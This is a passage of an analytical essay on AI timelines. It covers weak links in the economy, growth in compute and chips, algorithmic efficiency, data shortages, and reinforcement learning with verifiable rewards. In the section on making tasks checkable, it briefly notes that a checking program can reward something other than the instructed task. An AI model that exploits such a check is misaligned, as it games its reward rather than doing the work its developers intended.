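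### A test inside software development

Software is a good place to look for weak links because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

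Tools that complete code as a developer types raised the number of commits (recorded sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. However, the gains shrank at each later stage of software development.

| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
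| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. AI can write code faster, but people still have to review it and decide what to release. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found that the number of new apps had risen, but total use of apps in their first three months hadn't, and a larger proportion of new apps had almost no users.

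This is some of the best direct evidence for weak links, but it has gaps. The study counts releases without measuring how much each one contains, and it leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. More importantly, reviewing code is cognitive work that AI might soon take over, so the weak links the study found may not last.

The same pattern can occur within a single job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised people to stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the work they do besides reading scans. He thinks automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise wages, because the remaining 25% become more valuable, whereas automating all the tasks lowers wages.

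### Objections to the model

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve machines in the same fixed pattern across all tasks. In reality, inventors work on what pays best. If half of all tasks became free at *σ* = 0.5, everyone would spend their whole income on the other half, so whoever automated some of it could earn a fortune. Karnofsky made a similar point about weaknesses in AI models. This incentive should speed up automation, but strong incentives have failed before. Health care and education have taken a growing share of spending for decades and remain hard to make more efficient.

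Coey also suggests treating AI as a new kind of labour. Companies could increase the number of digital workers by investing more, so the slow growth of the human workforce would matter less. Jones and Tonetti already let machines replace people completely at any given task, so the disagreement is about whether automation continues one task at a time. A digital worker that could learn almost any job would take over many tasks at once, and the wait for the last weak links to be automated could be short.

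The blog Bayesian Investor develops this idea further, forecasting general-purpose robots that work about as well as a typical person by around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Once machines can do all the essential work, *σ* between human and machine tasks stops mattering, though other weak links, such as energy, would still limit growth. If the robots arrive on time, this argument is a strong objection to a forecast of 2.5% growth in 2075. But the blog's evidence is mostly that AI has improved quickly at cognitive tasks, and the claim that the same trend extends to physical work is the most doubtful part of its argument.

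Another limitation is that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before coding agents and before most firms used AI. Their second simulation only partly addresses this. It starts with firms automating about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. If that rate stayed constant, people would still do about 45% of today's human tasks after 20 years. The rate rises over time in the simulation, but anyone who thinks, as Lifland and colleagues do, that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 would still find this fast case much too slow. However, nobody can calibrate a model on an economy full of digital workers, because none has existed. The history of automation is a reasonable default for anyone who doubts that AI will break the pattern, but it is weak evidence against the view that AI has already broken it.

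Finally, Coey suggests that people and AI might do the difficult tasks together, with AI making the person faster. Korinek and colleagues allow for this. In their model, the immediate effect on productivity is the same whether AI replaces a worker or helps one, as long as the cost of the task falls by the same amount.

Finally, the value of *σ* is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. A review of these studies favours 0.3, while more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits, because the studies also pick up firms switching tasks from people to machines. They also cite the share of income that goes to the owners of computers, which fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computers had spread everywhere. In the model, the share falls like this when *σ* is below 1,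 although current spending on AI chips may push it up again.

Korinek and colleagues note, however, that some estimates based on occupations put *σ* above 1, in which case no task would be essential. Even a value of 0.75 would raise the gain from free cognitive work from 19% to 240%. *σ* may also be higher in the long run, since firms can redesign products to use less of whatever is scarce. The evidence favours a value below 1, but nobody has measured *σ* under changes as large as unlimited cognitive work.

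### Late AI and late growth

The economists' model takes AI's capabilities as given and calculates how much they raise output. Most of its conclusions would hold even if AI learned to do all cognitive work next year, so it doesn't support the argument, often made from weak links, that powerful AI will arrive late. In the earlier example, AI can do all remote work in year *T* and growth jumps *D* years later. Weak links in the wider economy lengthen *D* but don't change *T*.

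AI research may have weak links of its own, which would delay *T*. But that is a separate argument and needs its own evidence.

Distinguishing the two claims also helps explain why experts disagree. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. Even when they assumed that AI would surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall only from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall.

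AI could have substantial effects and be dangerous even if growth stayed slow. Jones thinks weak links could delay the benefits of AI while bringing its risks forward, because breaking one link can be enough to do great harm. An AI with superhuman programming skills could help someone hack the financial system or a virology lab while the economy was still growing at 2% a year.

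## Whether computing power and efficiency can keep growing

Forecasts that extend compute trends rely on effective compute continuing to grow more than tenfold a year. This growth depends on how quickly companies can build chip factories and power stations, how long investors will pay for them, and whether researchers keep finding better algorithms.

### Current growth rates

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, found that developers had increased the training compute of leading models 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. It expected the world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, to grow 2.3-fold a year, but the stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that better algorithms reduce the training compute needed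 to reach a given level of ability about sixfold a year.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | 4- to 5-fold | 2010–2025 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of the world's AI chips | 3-fold | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's total computing power | About 4-fold | 2024 and 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Computation per dollar | About 1.3-fold | Long-run average | Epoch AI |
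| Efficiency of algorithms | About 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | Estimate of December 2025 | Ho and colleagues |

Training runs can grow faster than the stock of AI chips because each one uses only a small part of it, about 2.5% in 2025. If runs grew 4.5-fold a year and the stock 2.3-fold, a single run would need every AI chip in the world after five and a half years. If the stock kept tripling each year, that would take nine years. Developers would have to slow the growth of training runs well before then, because they also need chips to serve customers and test new ideas.

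### What growth to 2030 requires

Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that the trends could continue until 2030, when the largest models would use 1,000 times as much training compute as the leading models of the time. It considered money, electricity, chips and data, and found no compelling reason why any of them would stop growth before then.

The largest cluster of chips would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. Epoch AI thought investors might pay for it because AI companies' revenue was tripling every year. Revenue has since grown even faster. By May 2026, total capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and it used up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies leading the construction.

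Electricity use has also grown faster than expected. Epoch AI projected that power demand for frontier AI would rise 2.1-fold a year, but OpenAI's data-centre capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Epoch AI expected AI data centres to use roughly 1–2% of the world's electricity by 2030, so the main difficulty is getting enough power to particular places quickly. If one site can't get enough power from the grid, a developer can spread the work across several.

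Making AI chips requires both factories to produce processors and advanced packaging to join them to fast memory. Particle.news' *TSMC Lifts 2030 Chip Market Outlook to $1.5 Trillion on AI Surge* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, expects its main type of packaging to grow by over 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. This is slower than the growth in computing power, but each package also performs more computation than earlier ones.

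Training datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year, and good text written by people was becoming scarce. Epoch AI expected developers to make up the shortfall with images, video and AI-generated text. That would provide enough data for larger training runs, but it wouldn't necessarily teach models to do real jobs.

### Longer waits for each expansion

In another 2025 analysis, Epoch AI was less optimistic about how much total compute a single company could acquire. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because overestimating the returns would cost them hundreds of billions of dollars. They would rather fund a tenfold expansion and see what it earns before deciding about the next, but each expansion takes longer than the last.

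| What the company has to do | Its investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power station | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

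Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait, which would delay the trillion-dollar cluster to about 2035.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Epoch AI mentions 8 months for each tenfold increase in its closing caveats, and says that 4 months is also plausible. If a 2.2-fold expansion takes one year at first, and each tenfold increase adds a fixed amount to that time, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in late 2035 with an added year, early 2034 with 8 months, and mid-2032 with 4 months.

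OpenAI hasn't slowed down yet. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Some projects have also been much quicker than the table suggests, such as Elon Musk's xAI building its Colossus data centre in 122 days. But these expansions could still rely on existing chip factories, and the longest waits begin when companies need new ones.

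### The one-off gain from diverting chips to AI

AI chip production could grow so quickly because AI at first used only a small share of a huge industry's output. Before ChatGPT, manufacturers already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and their factories could switch easily to new designs. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022.

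The number of machines that print chips is growing by only 20% a year, according to Wiblin. Yet TSMC expects demand for AI wafers to be 11 times as high in 2026 as in 2022, or about 82% growth a year. Much of the difference has to come from production that would otherwise have gone to phones, computers and games.

Chipmakers can divert production from other chips to AI chips only once. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI accounts for just under 60% of output from TSMC's N3 process in 2026 and should account for 86% in 2027. That shift alone would increase AI chip output by more than 40% without any new machines, but diverting the remaining 14% would add only another 16%. TSMC's next process, N2, may offer less to divert, since Apple took nearly all of N3's output at first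 but SemiAnalysis expects it to take less than half of N2's.

Wiblin expects AI to use a huge share of the world's chips and memory by 2030. After that, growth would have to come from more machines and better chips. If the number of machines kept growing by 20% a year and chips improved by about 30% a year, computing power would grow about 1.6-fold a year, about half the current multiple. Manufacturers might expand faster if prices are high. TSMC already plans to increase capacity for its two newest processes by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, although new processes start from a small base.

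TSMC's forecast implies a sharp slowdown. The Taipei Times (2026) reported in May that the company expected worldwide chip revenue to rise from over $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.5 trillion in 2030. TSMC thought AI and other high-performance computing could make up 55% of the 2030 figure, or about $825 billion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue alone is already running at an annual rate of more than half that, and Nvidia expects rapid growth next year. TSMC's forecast looks too low, although the figures aren't fully comparable because Nvidia also sells networking equipment and complete systems.

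The leading AI companies have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of it at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. To keep quadrupling after that, worldwide AI spending would have to more than double each year. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of today's world output.

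Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already making the economy grow dramatically faster. Still, it doesn't expect progress to stop when spending stops growing. Companies would keep adding chips for years on a flat budget, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could train new models with the same amount of compute.

### What Anthropic revealed about its training runs

These limits matter less if developers need less hardware than outsiders had assumed, and figures Anthropic disclosed on December 4, 2026 suggest that they do. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and many used far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The figures come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied to a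 proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies agree to pause at certain levels of prediction error.

Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which is well below the trend. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. If the largest runs had grown 4- to 5-fold a year since then, they would have reached about 1.3 × 10^27 to 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026, so most Claude models used less than a tenth of that. The comparison is a little unfair, because the trend describes only the largest runs and a few Claude models may have been much larger than the rest. But IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that the models below 10^26 included some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also said that a large part of the recent gains in ability came from better algorithms.

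In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used less than 10^26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (Mollick's note, quoted in Willison 2025). Most of Anthropic's 2026 models may well have been bigger, but they still used less than 10^26 FLOP.

Kaplan also showed that models with the same prediction error can differ greatly in ability. After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models, had almost the same prediction error after the first stage of training, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either and scored 137. The scaling laws behind the original compute forecasts therefore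 do not account for much of the recent progress.

But reinforcement learning also uses compute, so a constant prediction error doesn't show that compute was unimportant. Larger models still bring gains. Wiblin describes a jump on the same index when Anthropic introduced Mythos, which seemed to bring six months of progress in three months. Mythos is rumoured to have had about five times as many parameters as Anthropic's previous largest models.

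Kaplan's figures strengthen the case that transformative AI will arrive early. If Anthropic reached the frontier with training runs below 10^26 FLOP, it could make them many times larger before money or chips ran out. McCandlish expects progress to speed up even without much larger runs, as AI does more of the research into algorithms.

But the figures also make any particular date less certain. Analysts can estimate how much compute there will be in two years by counting chips and looking at factories under construction. They have no comparable way to predict algorithmic discoveries, and a compute forecast depends more on those discoveries the faster algorithms improve relative to hardware.

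### How well anyone can measure algorithmic progress

Ho and colleagues had the same difficulty in estimating how fast algorithms improve. They combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, *C*, and related it to training compute *F* by

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained all the models in a generation in the same way. The average value of *k* was 0.168. At the frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

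The result depends heavily on *k*. The second generation of Llama models alone gives an annual gain of 4-fold, while the third alone gives 20-fold. Forecasts vary widely across the full range, from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. In the earlier example, closing a 100-million-fold gap would take about 13 years with no progress, 6 years with 6-fold annual progress, and 3.5 years with 50-fold.

The central estimate supports McCandlish's view of algorithms. Frontier models improved by 0.55 points a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, and better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3. If developers had never increased training compute, models would still have improved at slightly more than half their actual pace.

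### Whether better algorithms need more compute

That conclusion assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the most important improvements don't. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed many of the improvements from small models, one at a time and together, and found a combined efficiency gain of less than tenfold.

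Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and the amount of data added another 3.7-fold gain, which also depends on scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct.

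If this pattern continues, slower growth in compute would also slow the measured improvement in algorithms. Some of the past improvement came from old discoveries that became more useful as training runs grew. If a developer switched to Transformers and then made its runs larger every year, its algorithms would appear to keep improving relative to LSTMs, even if it discovered nothing new. Researchers might also overlook good ideas that help only in runs larger than they can afford.

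However, Gundlach and colleagues' own models had at most 29 million parameters, so the researchers had to extrapolate a long way to the training runs of 2023. They also left out reinforcement learning, which has since become a major source of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models.

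Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, replies that the effect on current estimates is probably small. He thinks AI companies compare each new model with their own recent algorithms, not with designs from a decade ago. In his hypothetical example, a company triples its training compute in a year and measures an efficiency gain of about 3-fold. The new algorithms would still have given a 2.5-fold gain at the previous year's scale, so only the difference between the two gains comes from scale.

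Davidson's argument is convincing for measurements made over a year or so, but he is guessing how companies make those measurements. His argument also doesn't show that researchers would find as many new ideas if compute grew slowly. Anthropic kept most of its training runs fairly small in 2026, but its spending on compute and infrastructure rose more than fourfold, and some of that money paid for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes much of the company's faster progress to this research compute. Algorithms would probably keep improving after a slowdown in chips, but more slowly.

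### What a slowdown after 2030 would do to the dates

Suppose training compute grows 4-fold a year until the end of 2030 and 1.6-fold a year after that. Algorithms might keep improving 6-fold a year, or their progress might slow in proportion to compute growth, to about 2-fold a year. The table shows when a developer would have enough effective compute, starting from December 2026.

| Increase in effective compute needed | No slowdown | Only compute slows | Compute and algorithms slow |
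|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 100-million-fold | 2032 | 2033 | 2035 |
| Trillion-fold | 2035 | 2037 | 2043 |

Forecasts for the next three years barely depend on what happens after 2030. Lifland and colleagues could be right about 2027 even if every limit on chips and money is real. A slowdown after 2030 matters much more to someone who thinks transformative AI needs a very large increase in effective compute. Most of the delay in that case comes from algorithmic progress slowing along with growth in computing power.

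Erdil's date hardly changes, because he already assumes much slower growth. He forecasts enough computation for AI workers in 20 years, with the world's AI compute growing only about 1.7-fold a year. If it tripled every year until 2030 and then grew 1.6-fold a year, it would reach his target around 2038, about seven years before his date. Forecasters who think the main obstacle is data or the ability to carry out long projects would also keep much the same dates, unless they expect more compute to help overcome that obstacle.

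A slowdown would also make disagreements about the compute requirement more important. Without a slowdown, a forecaster who thinks transformative AI needs a 10,000-fold increase in compute and another who thinks it needs a trillion-fold increase give dates six years apart. If compute growth and algorithmic progress both slow after 2030, their dates are 14 years apart.

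## Whether there is enough data to learn real jobs

People use "data bottleneck" for three claims. The best known is that developers are running out of human text. The second is that most jobs leave little record of how people do them and give feedback too slowly for a model to practise. The third is that models need far more examples than people do and stop learning once deployed. Each claim needs its own evidence, because more web pages would do little to help a model learn a sales manager's job.

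### How long human text will last

Language models split text into short pieces called tokens, each about 0.8 English words. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate that web pages indexed by search engines held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024. They assume that developers can use 10–40% of this text without making their models worse, and that training on it repeatedly can be as useful as having up to five times as much data. After these adjustments, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

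Datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate Villalobos and colleagues expected a single training run to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. The date depends on compute. A developer who balances model size and data in the most efficient way needs

*D* = √(20*C*/6)

tokens for a run of *C* FLOP. Because of the square root, a hundredfold increase in compute requires only ten times as much text. The stock would run out at about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 100 times the largest training run known to Epoch AI, that of xAI's Grok 4.

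Developers often use more text than the formula recommends, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its largest 2026 model on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), while the formula gives only about 6 trillion for a run of that size, roughly 10^25 FLOP. But 33 trillion is just over twice the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024, so dataset size grew about 1.5-fold a year between these two openly documented models. At that pace DeepSeek would reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2031, rather than at the end of 2028 at the older rate.

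Developers already get more training data out of human text by having models rewrite it. A data company generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, mostly by rephrasing web pages, for the models in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the largest of which trained on 17 trillion tokens. *It's All Training* (2026) went further and trained small models only on synthetic text derived from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One of them came within 5 points of a similar-sized Alibaba model trained on far more text, though it lagged on questions that reward broad knowledge of the web. The text generators had learned from examples supplied by a stronger model, so the experiment shows how to pass on existing knowledge efficiently, which is easier than producing knowledge that no model yet has.

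Reinforcement learning needs even less human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 model started from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and generated trillions of tokens while attempting them. A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to stop training runs from growing this decade, so it's a poor reason to forecast that transformative AI will arrive late.

### Why code and mathematics come first

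The shortage of records about work is more serious. A law firm's files contain the final contract but rarely the reason a partner struck out a clause, and Ramani and Wang found that much of what experts know is not written down. Reinforcement learning offers a way around this because the model learns from its own attempts, but it needs feedback on which attempts worked.

With verifiable rewards, a program does this. Training goes through the following steps:

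1. A developer prepares a task, which consists of an instruction, a starting state and a program that checks the result.
2. The model attempts the task several times, in different ways.
3. The checking program gives each attempt a score, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The training program adjusts the model so that the choices in better-than-average attempts become more likely and those in the others less likely.
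5. The adjusted model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

In a simple version, each attempt counts in proportion to its score minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt counts zero and the model learns nothing. Tasks must therefore be neither too easy nor too hard. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which trained a model to use software tools, started with 10,000 tasks and kept about 2,000 after removing those that were too easy, too hard or faulty.

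Writing good tasks also takes a lot of work. As *UI-Mate* (2026) explains, the checking program must output 0 for the starting state and 1 for a completed task, but a program can meet both conditions and still reward something other than the instructed task.

Code and mathematics suit this method very well. A computer can run a program's tests in seconds, restore the starting state exactly and repeat this a million times without hurting anyone. Wiblin calls this high feedback density, and says METR and many others have found it the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest. A sales manager gets no such feedback, because nobody can replay last quarter to find out whether a lower price would have kept a customer.

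### Waiting for the world to answer

Sanders and Christiano argued about this problem in 2023. In the ten-step estimate, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 40% chance that AI would find a way to learn faster than people by 2043. Sanders compared driving with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. A computer can simulate a board game perfectly and work out who won, but simulations of driving are imperfect, so companies have to send out fleets to cover millions of miles. They also pay people to judge what the car did, because waiting for real collisions would cost even more. Sanders also struggled to imagine how an AI could become the world's best swimming instructor by trial and error on children. He argued that when a learner has to see the consequences of one action before choosing the next, the lessons must come one after another, and extra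 chips don't shorten them.

Christiano replied that developers can run tens of thousands of copies at once and pool what they learn. He thought 10,000 copies would very likely cut the learning time at least tenfold, which was all the forecast required. Judging by existing methods, he estimated that training might take about 10,000 sequential rounds, or roughly a year for a task that lasts an hour, and he found it hard to think of physical tasks that give no useful feedback within an hour. He also expected skills to transfer. People learn to operate an unfamiliar machine in tens of hours because they have done related things before, and an AI could likewise learn from simulations and from predicting what experts do. Sanders agreed with nearly all of this but still expected real-world interaction to be a substantial bottleneck.

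If training takes *n* rounds in sequence and the feedback for each round arrives after a delay *h*, the total wait is *n* × *h*. Running more copies can reduce *n* by making each round more informative, but it doesn't shorten *h*.

Models that have already read about a task can learn it with a much smaller *n* than Christiano assumed. Yin, Fu and colleagues (*Where and What to Reward?*, 2026) substantially improved small language models in 60 rounds of about 1,000 attempts each, and *Rufus-Air* used 68 training steps for its tool tasks.

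| Delay before feedback | Wait for 10,000 rounds | Wait for 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7 days | 1 hour |
| 1 hour | 14 months | 2.5 days |
| 1 day | 27 years | 2 months |
| 1 month | 830 years | 5 years |
| 1 year | 10,000 years | 60 years |

Christiano's reply is convincing for work that gives feedback within a day, which includes most physical skills and a lot of office work. Sanders's argument is stronger for work like business strategy, where the results of a decision may take a year to appear. Sixty rounds is also optimistic, since these runs taught small models fairly simple skills. Enough time and money can still overcome slow feedback, as they eventually did for driverless taxis.

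Sanders himself mentioned one way to avoid the wait. An AI might first become excellent at AI research, then at many other tasks, and apply enough of that understanding to swimming lessons that no child ever drowned. This depends on how well skills transfer.

### How far training on checkable tasks carries over

The open question is how much training on checkable tasks improves work that no program can check. One way to measure this is to compare it with training on the uncheckable work itself:

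*S* = (gain from training on checkable tasks) / (gain from training on the work itself).

If *S* is close to 1 for most jobs, developers can keep training models on code and mathematics, and the models' other abilities will improve too. If it is close to 0, this training will produce models that are superhuman at programming but still mediocre at management. Wiblin says the size of this spillover is one of the four biggest disagreements about timelines, and that outsiders still know very little about it. AI companies may know more from their own experiments, but he is not aware of any that have published them.

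Yin and colleagues ran the most direct public test. They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts at a time and changed only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. One version practised competition mathematics with an automatic check. Another answered open-ended requests, and a reward model trained on people's preferences scored its answers. The last column below shows *S*, calculated from their results.

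| Model and test of open-ended answers | Before | After mathematics | After open-ended requests | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, AlpacaEval | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 0.45 |
| 4 billion parameters, Arena-Hard | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 0.71 |
| 8 billion parameters, AlpacaEval | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 | 0.43 |
| 8 billion parameters, Arena-Hard | 45.6 | 69.0 | 85.1 | 0.59 |

Training on mathematics produced roughly half the gain, even though it never rewarded a well-written answer. More checkable training didn't increase the gain, and a model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. This counts against the hope that developers can reach every other ability just by scaling up verifiable rewards.

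These ratios are rough. The starting models had no training as assistants, so almost any practice at answering might have helped, which would make *S* too high. But AI judges scored the answers and may share the reward model's biases, which would make *S* too low. The experiment also covered only single replies, which are very different from managing a project.

Transfer between checkable subjects is uneven. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models improve at mathematics by practising almost anything, but improve at logic puzzles and work with tables mainly through direct practice. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found a similar pattern for mathematics and puzzles. The 2025 paper's explanation is that models have already read a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and that reinforcement learning brings this knowledge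 out. If so, transfer will be weakest where it is needed most, in jobs that people rarely write about.

The results conflict even for a single pair of subjects. Training models on mathematics often made them worse at coding in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), but better in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) and in Yin and colleagues' experiment. The amount of transfer evidently depends on the model and the training method as well as the subjects.

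### Making more work checkable

If developers can turn more jobs into scored tasks, they don't have to rely on transfer. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) simulated a customer-support department with 23 software tools in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* and had experts write the marking criteria. After training there, GLM 4.6, an open Chinese model, completed 37% of new tasks, up from 25%. They also report gains outside the simulation, but they work for Surge AI, which builds such environments commercially.

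Similar training has helped on GDPval, a set of well-specified tasks that OpenAI collected from 44 professions. *Agent-R²* (2026) trained a model of 4 billion parameters on synthetic office work, and the model beat an older one almost 60 times its size. Imitating expert examples helped more with the office tasks, while reinforcement learning helped more with tasks outside the office, which the training had targeted less directly. *OfficeTown* (2026) raised a model's GDPval score from 65.75 to 73.65 by training it in simulated organisations. But that model learned from stronger models, so the result doesn't yet show how the strongest models would improve.

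The cost of such tasks shouldn't stop AI companies. If experts wrote 5,000 tasks for each of 1,000 occupations at $1,000 per task, the total would be $5 billion, a tenth of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. The harder problem is work for which experts can't say in advance what a good result looks like, such as open-ended writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models trained on open-ended writing without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but poor text.

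According to Wiblin, the best models outperformed professionals on about 40% of GDPval tasks in September 2025. By July 2026, AI graders preferred the professional's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time, yet AI managers were still losing money in real shops. The improvement on GDPval may reflect spillover from code and mathematics, or AI companies may have trained their models on similar office tasks. Nobody outside the companies can tell which. DeepSeek, at least, trains separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each with its own rewards, and then trains one model to imitate them all, rather than relying on spillover.

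### Learning from few examples and on the job

People need far less data than models do. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 30 years would get through about 1.3 billion words. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 20,000 times as many. The comparison understates how much data people get, since they also learn by seeing and doing, but that can hardly account for the whole difference.

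Recent research has narrowed the gap a little. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reached the same prediction error with about a fifth of the text by using larger models, repeating the data and combining several models. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random words from the model during part of its training, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. Both methods use more compute to make up for having less data, as the extrapolators would expect. A fivefold saving is small compared with a factor of 20,000, though it would delay running out of human text by up to two years if datasets grew 2.4-fold a year.

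A new employee also keeps learning after the first day, an ability researchers call continual learning. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so information about a client from Monday is lost by Tuesday unless software saves it and adds it to the model's input again. Longer inputs partly make up for this. DeepSeek-V4 can process a million tokens at once, and at that length it needs only 27% as much computation for each new token as the previous version. But a million tokens is only about a week of full-time reading, far less than the years of work an experienced employee remembers.

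Changing a model's parameters on the job could also damage its old skills. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on open-ended requests and then on mathematics, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. Mixing the two kinds of prompt under one reward model kept the gains in mathematics and most of those in open-ended answers. Developers can mix old and new material when they retrain a model centrally, but this would be harder for a model that learns one employer's business day by day.

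### Why coding agents could do without it

Coding agents became useful in late 2025 without any visible breakthrough in continual learning, which is the extrapolators' strongest point. Programming, however, is unusually easy to do without remembering earlier work. The code, the tests and the history of changes are all in writing, so an agent can read much of what it needs each time it starts. In many other jobs, the equivalent knowledge is in colleagues' heads. The success of coding agents is therefore strong evidence that AI can do a great deal of work without continual learning, but much weaker evidence that it can do all remote work without it.

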